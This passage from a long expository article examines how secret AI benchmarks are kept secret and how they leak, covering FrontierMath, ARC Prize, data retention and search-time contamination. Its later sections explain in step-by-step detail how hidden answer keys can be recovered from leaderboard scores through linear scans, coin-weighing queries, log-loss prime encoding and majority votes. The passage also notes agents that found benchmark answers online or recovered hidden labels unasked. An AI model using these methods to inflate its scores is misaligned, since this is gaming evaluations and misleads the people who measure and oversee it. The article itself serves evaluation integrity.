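NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test also runs companies' submitted algorithms on images that the companies never see. In the 2006 round, Truong and colleagues report, NIST tested every vendor's algorithm on the same data in the same computing environment. NIST often keeps the images secret after a round ends, so companies can't use them to prepare for the next round.

A company in this position can't label the images itself or train on them, but it could still overfit to them by submitting new versions often enough and seeing the error rates. Limiting how often each vendor may submit therefore matters as much as keeping the images secret. Large test sets also help, because chance affects their scores less and a vendor gains less by picking the best of many submissions.

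The vendors have to trust NIST with their products. They have some reason to, since it is a government institute that doesn't sell face recognition and accepts entries from any vendor. Developers of closed language models may be less willing to hand over their weights, because weights are expensive to produce and a thief could run the model without the developer.

### Private leaderboards and private portions

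Scale AI, a company that sells data labelling and model evaluation, uses secret questions for its SEAL leaderboards, which rank language models in areas such as coding and mathematics. Experts write and review the questions. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI blocks models that may already have received the questions through an API.

A rule like this allows for the possibility that a secret set is clean for only one test per developer. Once a developer's first model has answered the questions on the developer's servers, Scale AI has to write new questions, exclude the developer's next model, or trust that nobody kept the old ones. Only writing new questions keeps the comparison both complete and clean, but it is expensive, and Truong and colleagues describe SEAL's updates as irregular.

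Humanity's Last Exam (2025), a benchmark of very difficult questions, has both public and private questions. Researchers can use the public questions to see what the test involves and study a model's mistakes, and the private ones to check for overfitting. If a model does much better on the public questions, its developer has probably fitted it to them. This inference is only sound if the two sets are equally difficult, which is easiest to ensure by dividing the questions at random. The comparison also doesn't work for models that have seen both sets.

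### FrontierMath's holdout

The company that paid for FrontierMath can see most of the test. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. The answers are mostly numbers or symbolic expressions, so a program can grade them. As *First Proof* points out, that also makes the problems suitable for reinforcement learning, and a developer with the solutions could easily train on them.

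Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problem statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

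Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later said that it should have been more open with them.

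Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout when it published these terms, after the o3 announcement. Until then, the main protection was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, which an Epoch AI representative described in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Outsiders could not check it. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't by itself prevent a developer from using the scores to choose between versions of a model.

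By the time of GPT-5.4, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with solutions. The holdout therefore consists of 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 for which only the solutions are hidden, and 20 problems in Tier 4 for which both the questions and the solutions are hidden.

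These divisions allow a direct test of whether OpenAI's access helped its models. The table combines the GPT-5.4 figures with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | Solved, of problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Solved, of held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

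On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not received in advance, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Epoch AI concluded from the first result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", and found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

That is reassuring but not conclusive. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. A holdout of 53 problems is too small to detect a modest benefit. In Tier 4, if the held-out problems happen to be easier, this could conceal a benefit from OpenAI's access to the others. Scores on the same two groups for models from companies without access would help, because a difference in difficulty should affect all the models, whereas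 a benefit from access should appear only in OpenAI's.

Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark on 12 June 2026, with 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of the 338 are public. Epoch AI's current page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of the problems but gives no numbers. Epoch AI removed twelve problems and corrected many more, so the earlier figures may no longer apply exactly.

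An evaluator can also limit what a developer's staff see during a test. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a run in which Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems into the system and collected the answers itself. The developers did not see the problems or watch the system work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems. This arrangement keeps the problems from the people who could tune the system to them, as long as the developers don't look at the records afterwards.

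### Secret content, public design

Truong and colleagues argue that the choice between a public and a secret benchmark is too crude. They want evaluators to keep a benchmark's content secret and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method of combining the results into a score. The design is the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

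One model for withholding test items is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later university grades. Readers can use these to judge whether the test measures anything useful without seeing the current questions.

The argument for secret content draws on economic theories of incentives. In a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), an employer rewards a worker for performance on several measures but may conceal how much each one counts. Similarly, if an evaluator grades models on mathematics and coding, and everyone knows that mathematics counts for 80%, a developer may neglect coding. If the evaluator instead announces that a coin toss will decide which subject counts for 80%, a developer who dislikes risk will work on both. Ederer and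 colleagues show that randomizing the weights in this way can beat the best fully transparent scheme if the worker is risk-averse and knows more than the employer about which measures come easily to the worker.

Braverman and Garg (2020) reach a similar result for systems that classify people who can, with some effort, change their characteristics to get a better outcome. The classifier must be partly random to best balance accuracy against the effort people waste on gaming it. Truong and colleagues compare this with a hidden test set that changes from one test to the next. The same model might get a different score each time, so fitting it to one set of questions is less worthwhile.

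Truong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about how a test works can also do harm. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) calculate a "price of opacity" and find that hiding a classifier can make it less accurate, especially if its owner doesn't know what the people it judges believe about it. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) study groups that pool their results to infer the hidden rule, and find that groups with different information end up with different abilities to improve. AI developers that share their scores could also work out more about a fixed secret test than any of them could alone.

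Whether secrecy helps depends on what developers would do with the information. It helps if they would use it to memorize answers, but the evaluator may want them to see the test if that would lead them to make their models better at mathematics. This is a reason to publish the design, which gives developers a goal without giving them the answers. The theory gives weaker support to the exact boundary that Truong and colleagues draw. Ederer's result, for instance, concerns hidden weights. Truong and colleagues count weights as content, although readers need them to understand what a combined score means.

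### Can outsiders trust a test they cannot see?

The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check them. Researchers can't reproduce a result, study the questions a model got wrong, or confirm that the model hadn't seen them before. They may also miss mistakes in the answer key.

FrontierMath had many such mistakes. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems that had caused correct solutions from several OpenAI models to be marked wrong. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, it changed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. By then Epoch AI had been publishing scores on the faulty version for more than a year.

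Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that model rankings changed little after the corrections but scores rose across the board. The original scores were therefore roughly right for comparing models but too low as a measure of how much mathematics AI could do.

Outsiders might have noticed the faults sooner if they had been able to inspect more problems. If 42% of problems are faulty, a random sample of twelve has only about a 1 in 700 chance of containing no faulty ones. But an expert would have to work through each problem to find the faults, and a test's owner is likely to take extra care over the examples it publishes.

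Conflicts of interest are hard to detect for the same reason. Scale AI supplies training data to companies whose models it also ranks. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may follow the same patterns as the tests, which would give its customers' models an advantage even if no test question leaked. The concern about FrontierMath was that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see the solutions while its competitors could not.

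Defenders of secret tests point to several safeguards. Publishing the design lets readers judge whether a test is relevant, but it doesn't expose a wrong answer key. To catch such errors, an evaluator can let independent specialists examine the questions in confidence, as the College Board does with the SAT. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI also plans third-party reviews. An evaluator without a commercial stake, like NIST, gives readers one less reason for suspicion but can still make mistakes. A holdout that even the funder can't see, as at FrontierMath, lets the evaluator look for an unfair advantage without publishing any questions, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's account of who has seen what.

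Others would give up secrecy altogether and deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, publishes nearly all its questions along with the models' answers and the scoring programs, so anyone can look for errors. It withholds some medical questions to protect patients' privacy. Truong and colleagues object to this approach because developers can still train on whatever is public, deliberately or by accident.

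## What does a developer learn when a secret test runs on its servers?

When an evaluator tests a closed model on the developer's servers, encryption protects the questions in transit, but the server must decrypt them before the model can answer. The developer's systems may then delete each prompt as soon as the model replies, or keep it for some weeks in a log, which an employee may read while investigating suspected misuse. Outsiders can't see which of these happens, or whether the questions later end up in training data.

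The evaluator keeps the labels, but this protects the test less as models improve, because the developer has the model's answers as well as the questions. Suppose a model gets 95 of our 100 yes-or-no questions right. A developer that stored the transcript has an answer key that is 95% correct, without having paid an expert. It doesn't know which five answers are wrong, but it could train a smaller, cheaper model on the whole transcript and expect that model to score about 95 on the same test.

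### What zero data retention covers

The usual remedy is zero data retention. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI offers it to eligible customers, and its staff can't review those customers' prompts or the model's responses. The exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material, which the law requires the company to report.

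Whether the promise holds for a test depends on which features the evaluator uses. OpenAI warns developers that some functions may store session data even with zero data retention on. It also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for it.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises business customers to ask whether "zero retention" extends to logs, metadata and safety signals. Metadata shows which account sent the queries, when, and how long they were, though not the test questions themselves. The invoice also shows how much text a tester sent, because Anthropic charges by the token, at $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A dishonest developer that recognised an evaluator's account could give it a better version of the model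 than other customers get.

An evaluator can't check from outside whether the developer has deleted the test data. It has some reason to trust the developer's promise to do so, because developers make the same promise to companies in regulated industries and would lose those customers if they broke it. That incentive protects better against deliberate copying than against a misconfigured log that keeps the data by accident.

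### Web search opens a second route

A model that can search the web writes its own queries, which may repeat parts of the test question. The search company then receives that text, and an agreement between the evaluator and the developer doesn't necessarily bind that company.

Information can also flow the other way, from the web to the model. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested search-based agents on three public benchmarks (Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA). On about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark itself, with the correct answers, on Hugging Face. The agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

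If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the overall score is about 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 points. This is too small to matter on most tests, but Han and colleagues note that a change of 1% can alter the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking Hugging Face may also not be enough, because their further experiments suggested that it may not be the only source of answers.

A search can help a model without revealing the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes pages that contain both the question and the answer from pages that contain only the question or its specific context. Pages of the second kind can still narrow down where the model needs to look. In the mildest case, the search results include web addresses containing the benchmark's name.

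The 3% figure comes from benchmarks whose answers were already online, so it doesn't apply to a secret test. The bigger danger there is that the model's searches will put the questions into other companies' records. The evaluator can prevent this by switching search off, but then it can't measure how well the model works with search, which is how many people use it.

### ARC Prize's rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of interactive games. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks into three sets.

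| Set | Who receives the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and the companies whose servers run the models | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | Final ranking in ARC Prize's competition |

ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in its semi-private set and 120 in its private set. ARC Prize requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider whose model it tests, and it keeps web search off because a search could leak semi-private tasks. It still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

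ARC Prize bases each score on a single run costing no more than $10,000. This makes it harder for a developer to keep trying until it gets a lucky score, but it does little for secrecy, since a second run would send the developer the same tasks again. ARC Prize also tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing to help them improve a model. However, it often tests a model at several reasoning levels, which gives the developer more than one score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, reports 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at the "high" level and 90.4% at "max".

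ARC Prize requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month to qualify for its main leaderboard. It reasons that companies of this size are under commercial pressure to build models that work on more than a benchmark. They are, but they also advertise their benchmark scores, which gives them a reason to overfit.

Each additional company that receives the tasks is another place where they could leak, so one company's good record isn't enough. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 38 entries from 14 companies, dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026. If, for illustration, each company independently had a 2% chance of keeping the tasks by mistake, the probability that at least one did so would be about 25%.

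ARC Prize limits how many models it tests partly for this reason. It also accepts some submissions from independent researchers, who must publish their full solution. ARC Prize checks that the code doesn't log sensitive information, and it rarely verifies a submission that would send tasks to an untrusted outside service.

AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, but under its policy no donor gets access to the semi-private or private tasks. FrontierMath's funder, by contrast, has most of the problems.

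### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 ARC Prize's data retention rule kept it from testing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic required that it be able to keep the model's prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for organisations that normally had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A safety system that checks each prompt separately and then discards it would miss the pattern.

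ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the organization said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their proprietary questions.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored prompts. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, automated systems had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data. It says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission.

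Puzzles about coloured grids are unlikely to look dangerous, so Anthropic would probably have stored ARC Prize's tasks for 30 days and then deleted them. ARC Prize's refusal therefore protected it mainly against accidents and broken promises. But ARC Prize planned to use the semi-private set in many more tests, and an exception for Anthropic would have made it harder to insist on zero retention from everyone else.

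Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities faced a greater risk. Vals AI, which tests models on public and proprietary benchmarks, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. If the systems behind those refusals also flag prompts for review, Anthropic's reviewers could have read the questions that such an evaluator most wants to protect, and Anthropic could have kept them for longer than 30 days.

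Business customers objected too. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. Anthropic changed course around the start of September. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it announced a system that lets customers keep safety-monitoring data in cloud storage they control and sends warnings to their own staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with zero data retention.

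ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. By 22 November, its results page listed the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. These are probably semi-private scores, since the page's figures for Claude Opus 5 match those ARC Prize labels as semi-private elsewhere.

The results page doesn't give the date or terms of the test. Anthropic's temporary offer of zero data retention is the most likely explanation, although its *Covered Models* says the offer is for customers' "own internal business applications" and doesn't mention benchmarks. The retention rule may not explain the whole delay, because Anthropic also made Fable 5 unavailable for a time.

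The arrangement may not last, since Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer. The new system would let an evaluator hold the stored copies of its own questions. OpenAI is testing a similar system, in which its staff would see only the type and severity of any risk it detected. Both systems address what happens to the questions after the test, but the developer's servers still have to process them while it runs.

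### Does a narrowing gap reveal a leak?

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so overfitting should raise the public score first. If the semi-private tasks leak too, the semi-private score should start to catch up, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that they are leaking.

The gap also narrows when models get better. Suppose a model scores 60% on the public tasks and 50% on the semi-private ones. If a later model makes a tenth as many mistakes on each set, it scores 96% and 95%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1 even though nothing leaked.

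No score can exceed 100%, so

public score − semi-private score ≤ 100 − semi-private score.

Ten of the 38 entries on ARC Prize's results page score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Their public scores can be at most 1.5 points higher whether or not the semi-private tasks have leaked, so at this level the size of the gap is almost no help in detecting a leak.

Comparing mistakes would be more informative than comparing scores. In the example, the model makes 1.25 times as many mistakes on the semi-private tasks as on the public ones, before and after it improves. If this ratio fell towards 1, general improvement would be a less obvious explanation. But a model that scores 95% on 120 tasks makes only six mistakes, so one lucky answer would change the ratio by a sixth.

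Whether a semi-private score above or below the public score is a warning sign also depends on the version of the test. ARC Prize accepts a new score from independent researchers only if their public and semi-private results are close enough, and it sets the allowed gap based on how difficult each set is.

| Version | Which set is easier | Largest accepted difference | Likely effect of a semi-private leak |
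|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points | The gap narrows |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 points | The semi-private score rises above the public one |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points | The gap widens |

On ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private score should already be the higher of the two, so a leak would raise it further and widen the gap. Someone watching only for a narrowing gap would miss the leak.

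Chance is also a problem, especially for the 3-point limit. If a clean system has a true accuracy of 50% on both sets, and each set is a random draw of 120 tasks, its two scores will differ by more than 3 points almost two times out of three. Matching the difficulty of the two sets, as ARC Prize has tried to do, makes such differences less common, but exceeding the limit once would still be weak evidence of overfitting.

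ARC Prize could get cleaner evidence of a leak by running a model with published weights on its own machines and comparing the model's scores on the semi-private and private sets. Assuming the two sets are equally difficult, a leak of the semi-private tasks would raise only the semi-private score. With 120 tasks in each set and accuracy around 50%, though, the difference would have to be about 13 points to stand out clearly from chance.

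### What a model can know without a leak

Training on public tasks that resemble the secret ones can also prepare a model for the secret test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that this has happened with ARC-AGI.

ARC Prize gives models its tasks as grids of digits from 0 to 9. People usually see these digits as colours, but the prompts mention neither the colours nor the name of the test. Yet while working on a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The model probably did not get them from the standard colour codes for computer terminals, where green is 2 and magenta is 5. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model.

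This doesn't show that any semi-private task leaked. The first public tasks, which use the same digits, have been online since 2019, so the model could have learned the colours from them. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional. They believe the overfitting helps models solve the tasks, but they can't measure by how much.

An evaluator could estimate part of the effect by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols. This leaves the logic of most puzzles unchanged, so a lower score would suggest that the model had relied on the familiar format. This method wouldn't show how much the model had gained from practising similar rules.

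Zero data retention can't prevent this kind of overfitting, because it can happen without the developer ever seeing a secret task. The gap between public and semi-private scores may not reveal it either, since the same practice can raise both. Chollet and colleagues argue that it arises when the public and secret tasks are too alike. ARC-AGI-3, with its interactive games, was meant to require different abilities.

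Scores on the new version rose quickly too. The best result on ARC Prize's results page went from 7.78%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026, to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 in two ways, one of which uses the developer's own tools for managing long sessions. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% between those two results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributes that model's lead to stronger reasoning, and observed it translating tasks into algebra and working out equations for reflections. A model reciting stored solutions would have little need to do this, but the observation doesn't rule out that Opus 5 had also practised on similar games.

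### Running a test that neither side can read

Contracts ask the developer not to keep the questions. In principle, technology could stop it from seeing them at all, while also keeping the model's weights from the evaluator. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read. A test in an enclave would work as follows:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, grades the answers and releases only the score. Both inspect its code.
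2. The enclave starts the program, and the chip issues a signed fingerprint of the code that is running.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on. If anyone had changed the code, it would be different.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the program inside the enclave receives the keys.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

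Both sides still have to trust the company that made the chip. Attackers have broken enclaves, for instance by measuring how long operations take or how much power the chip uses. A large model runs on many chips at once, so all the chips and the connections between them need the same protection. The agreed program must also have no flaws that would let it release more than the score.

An enclave could also hinder safety monitoring. If the developer can't see the prompts, it can't look for misuse across them, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping data. That matters less for one agreed test than for a service open to the public.

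Cryptography can remove some of the need to trust hardware. Before a test, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves, without revealing the weights, that a model with that fingerprint gave certain answers to certain questions. This would stop a developer from secretly substituting a better model for the test. The developer would still see the questions, because it needs them to run the model and construct the proof.

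Hiding the questions takes a different technique, such as secure multi-party computation. Suppose a question contains the number 7 and the model has to multiply it by a weight of 3. The evaluator splits the 7 into 12 and −5 and sends each part to a separate server. One server calculates 36 and the other −15, and the evaluator adds the results to get 21. The 7 stays hidden from both servers as long as they don't share their parts. In this simple version both servers have the weight, so a developer that wanted to protect it would have to split it as well.

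A language model performs billions of such calculations for each word it writes. The servers can easily multiply by a known weight in parts, but for other steps they must exchange messages repeatedly. Generating a zero-knowledge proof also takes far more computation than running the model. Both methods are therefore much easier to use with small models and short tests than with the largest models and long tasks.

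ARC Prize's policy relies on contracts and new tasks, and mentions neither enclaves nor cryptography. Even a perfect enclave would have to release a score, and the score depends on the hidden answers.

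## How much can scores alone reveal about hidden answers?

If a scoring server for our 100 yes-or-no questions returns only the exact number of correct answers, someone who knows nothing about the subject can still work out the whole answer key.

The simplest method is to change one answer at a time. On a test of 100 yes/no questions, the submitter first answers "yes" to everything and scores, say, 47, so 47 of the labels are "yes". Next they change the answer to question 1 to "no" and resubmit. If the score rises to 48, the label is "no", and if it falls to 46, the label is "yes". Questions 2 to 99 take one more query each, and the last label follows from the original count of 47. The submitter therefore learns all 100 labels in 100 queries and can get full marks on the 101st.

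*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) calls this a linear scan and uses it as a baseline for more efficient attacks. The scan takes only a few lines of code, and some AI agents have recovered hidden labels without being asked.

### How much one score can carry

An exact score on n questions has n + 1 possible values, so it carries at most

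log₂(n + 1) bits,

where one bit is enough to settle one yes-or-no label. For n = 100 the limit is about 6.66 bits. The full key contains 100 bits, and 100 / 6.66 is just over 15, so no strategy can be sure of finding every label in fewer than 16 queries. Fifteen scores can form about 1.16 × 10³⁰ different sequences, but there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible keys. Some keys would therefore produce identical scores, and the submitter couldn't tell them apart.

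Even 16 is optimistic, because a list of guesses nearly always scores between 35 and 65, so its score reveals only about 4.4 bits on average. A submitter who fixes all the lists in advance needs at least 23 lists.

To get closer to the limit, the submitter has to change several answers at once. This is known in mathematics as the coin-weighing problem, where the task is to find the counterfeit coins in a pile by weighing groups of them on a spring scale. Here the counterfeit coins are the questions whose label is "yes". If the submitter starts from a list of all "no" and switches a group of answers to "yes", the change in the score shows how many labels in that group are "yes".

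Three such queries are enough to reveal the hidden answers to four questions. The submitter switches the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 in the first query, 1, 3 and 4 in the second, and 2, 3 and 4 in the third. These groups might contain two, two and one "yes" labels, respectively.

- The groups {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} have the same count, so questions 2 and 3 have the same label.
- The group {2, 3, 4} has one fewer than {1, 2, 4}, so question 1 is "yes" and question 3 is "no".
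- Question 2 is therefore also "no", which leaves question 4 as "yes".

The same three groups identify any combination of four labels. Splitting the test into 25 blocks of four takes 75 queries plus the starting list, or 76 instead of 100. Larger, overlapping groups need fewer queries. A 1960s construction by Bernt Lindström finds 100 labels in 39 queries plus the starting list, or 40 in total. As Feldman and colleagues note, the minimum number of queries for n labels grows in proportion to n / log n, and an efficient algorithm for reaching that rate has existed since 2009. Doubling the length of a test therefore less than doubles the number of queries needed to find all its labels.

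### Why log-loss reveals many labels at once

Many contests ask for probabilities instead of plain answers and score them by log-loss:

log-loss = −(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability that the submission gave to the correct answer to question i. Lower is better, and a submission that gives every correct answer a probability of 1 gets a log-loss of 0. Log-loss rewards well-judged confidence, which makes it useful to honest participants. But the submitter chooses the probabilities, and can choose them so that every possible key produces a different score.

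*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal et al., 2021) uses prime numbers to recover hidden yes/no answers from a single score. Suppose a test has five questions, and the submitter assigns them the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. For a question with prime p, the submitter gives "yes" a probability of p/(p + 1), so the five probabilities are 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. If the server returns an average log-loss of about 0.747, the submitter can calculate the product of the primes whose answer is "yes" by dividing 6,912, the product of all five values of p + 1, by e^(5 × 0.747). The result is about 165, which factors only as 3 × 5 × 11, so the answers to the second, third and fifth questions are "yes" and the other two are "no".

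1. Multiplying by −5 and taking the exponential gives the product of the five probabilities assigned to the correct answers, here 55/2304.
2. Multiplying by 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912 removes the denominators and leaves 165. This number is the product of the primes whose questions have the label "yes".
3. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11 and no other set of primes gives the same product, the second, third and fifth labels are "yes" and the other two are "no".

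With unlimited precision, a single log-loss score could reveal every label in a test of any length. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) describes such single-query attacks. But the counting limit also applies to log-loss, so a single score would need at least 2¹⁰⁰ distinguishable values to reveal 100 binary labels. That takes about 30 digits, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16.

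Aggarwal and colleagues tested the attack in ordinary arithmetic. A single query reliably recovered every label in tests of up to ten items, but it never worked on tests of more than 47. Spreading the attack over several queries overcame this limit. On a set of 25,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, 5,000 queries recovered every label, and the calculation took about 53 milliseconds. Checking one label per query would have taken 25,000 queries. The researchers didn't try to find the smallest number of queries that would work.

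Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, tried a similar attack in a real contest. Participants had to sort medical images into three categories to help choose treatments for women at risk of cervical cancer. In the first stage, Kaggle's server reported the log-loss on all 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day. Whitehill's program recovered up to six labels per submission by comparing the reported score with the scores that the 3⁶ = 729 possible label combinations would have produced. After 98 rounds, without training a classifier, he had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000, which put him fourth of 848 on the leaderboard.

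Exact accuracy would have been harder to exploit. The 512 three-way labels contain about 811 bits, and an accuracy score on 512 images carries at most about 9, so even a perfect attack would have needed at least 91 queries. No simple attack on accuracy comes near that minimum, whereas Whitehill's crude search needed almost as few queries against the metric he attacked. He had earlier shown that another common metric, AUC (how well a submission ranks positive cases above negative ones), can also reveal a few labels with certainty.

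### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that works with plain accuracy and doesn't single out any question. It never establishes a label for certain, but it raises the score quickly. In a slightly strengthened form, it goes as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note the scores.
2. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below half. On a yes-or-no test, a list with 48% right becomes one with 52% right.
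3. For each question, give the answer that most of the resulting lists give.

The original version discards the lists that scored below half, which wastes about half of the queries.

A short calculation shows how well this works. The score of a random list has a standard error of 1/(2√n), as a fraction of the test. On average it lands about 0.8 standard errors away from one half, in one direction or the other (the exact factor is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798). After the reversals every list is on the favourable side, so its average accuracy is about

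1/2 + 0.4/√n.

On 1,000 questions that is 51.3%, which is hardly worth having. But the lists are independent, so their small advantages add up. For any one question, the expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n, and the number of correct votes has a standard deviation of √k/2. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives 0.8√(k/n). The majority is therefore right with probability

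accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 1,000 questions, 100 queries bring the expected score to about 60%, and 1,000 queries bring it to about 79%. On fresh questions the same procedure would still score 50%.

As long as the gain is small, it is about 0.32√(k/n), so quadrupling the number of queries doubles it. This agrees with Blum and Hardt's theorem that, with probability 2/3, the attack gains at least on the order of √(k/n).

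A submitter can do a little better by giving more weight to lists that scored further from half. Feldman and colleagues use such weights and find that they beat the simple majority. A calculation like the one above shows that the best weights change the formula to Φ(√(k/n)), or about 84% at 1,000 queries.

Another improvement is to query questions in groups. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, divide the test into about as many groups as there are queries and give every question in a group the same answer. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 100 queries, the submitter learns whether "yes" or "no" is more common in each group of ten. Ten random labels split on average about 6.2 to 3.8, so giving each group its more common answer scores about 62%. With one question per group, the method becomes the linear scan.

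The table compares the expected scores on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions for a submitter who knows nothing about the subject.

| Queries | Keep the best random list | Majority vote | One group at a time | One question at a time, guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 54% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 62% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Picking the best of a batch soon yields little improvement, because each additional list is less likely to beat the current best. The majority vote gains more because it uses all of the scores. It also beats scanning single questions up to about 370 queries.

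The majority vote is the attack most likely to happen by accident. A team that trains a hundred versions of a model, keeps those that do well on the leaderboard and combines their predictions by majority vote is doing much the same thing. Some of the team's gain may be real, because averaging several models is a standard way to improve predictions. Feldman and colleagues point out that their weighted vote resembles boosting, a common technique for combining weak models into a strong one.

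The attack works even if the evaluator keeps the questions secret and runs each submitted model in-house. A dishonest developer could submit a program that scrambles the text of each question into a number and answers "yes" if the number is even. Each new version would use a different scrambling rule, which produces a new random list of answers. The final version would apply all the earlier rules to each question and combine their answers by vote. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might not notice, though reading the code would reveal the attack.

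### What rounding changes

Contest organisers often round the scores they release. On a test of 1,000 questions, changing one answer moves the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so rounding to whole percentage points seems to stop a linear scan.

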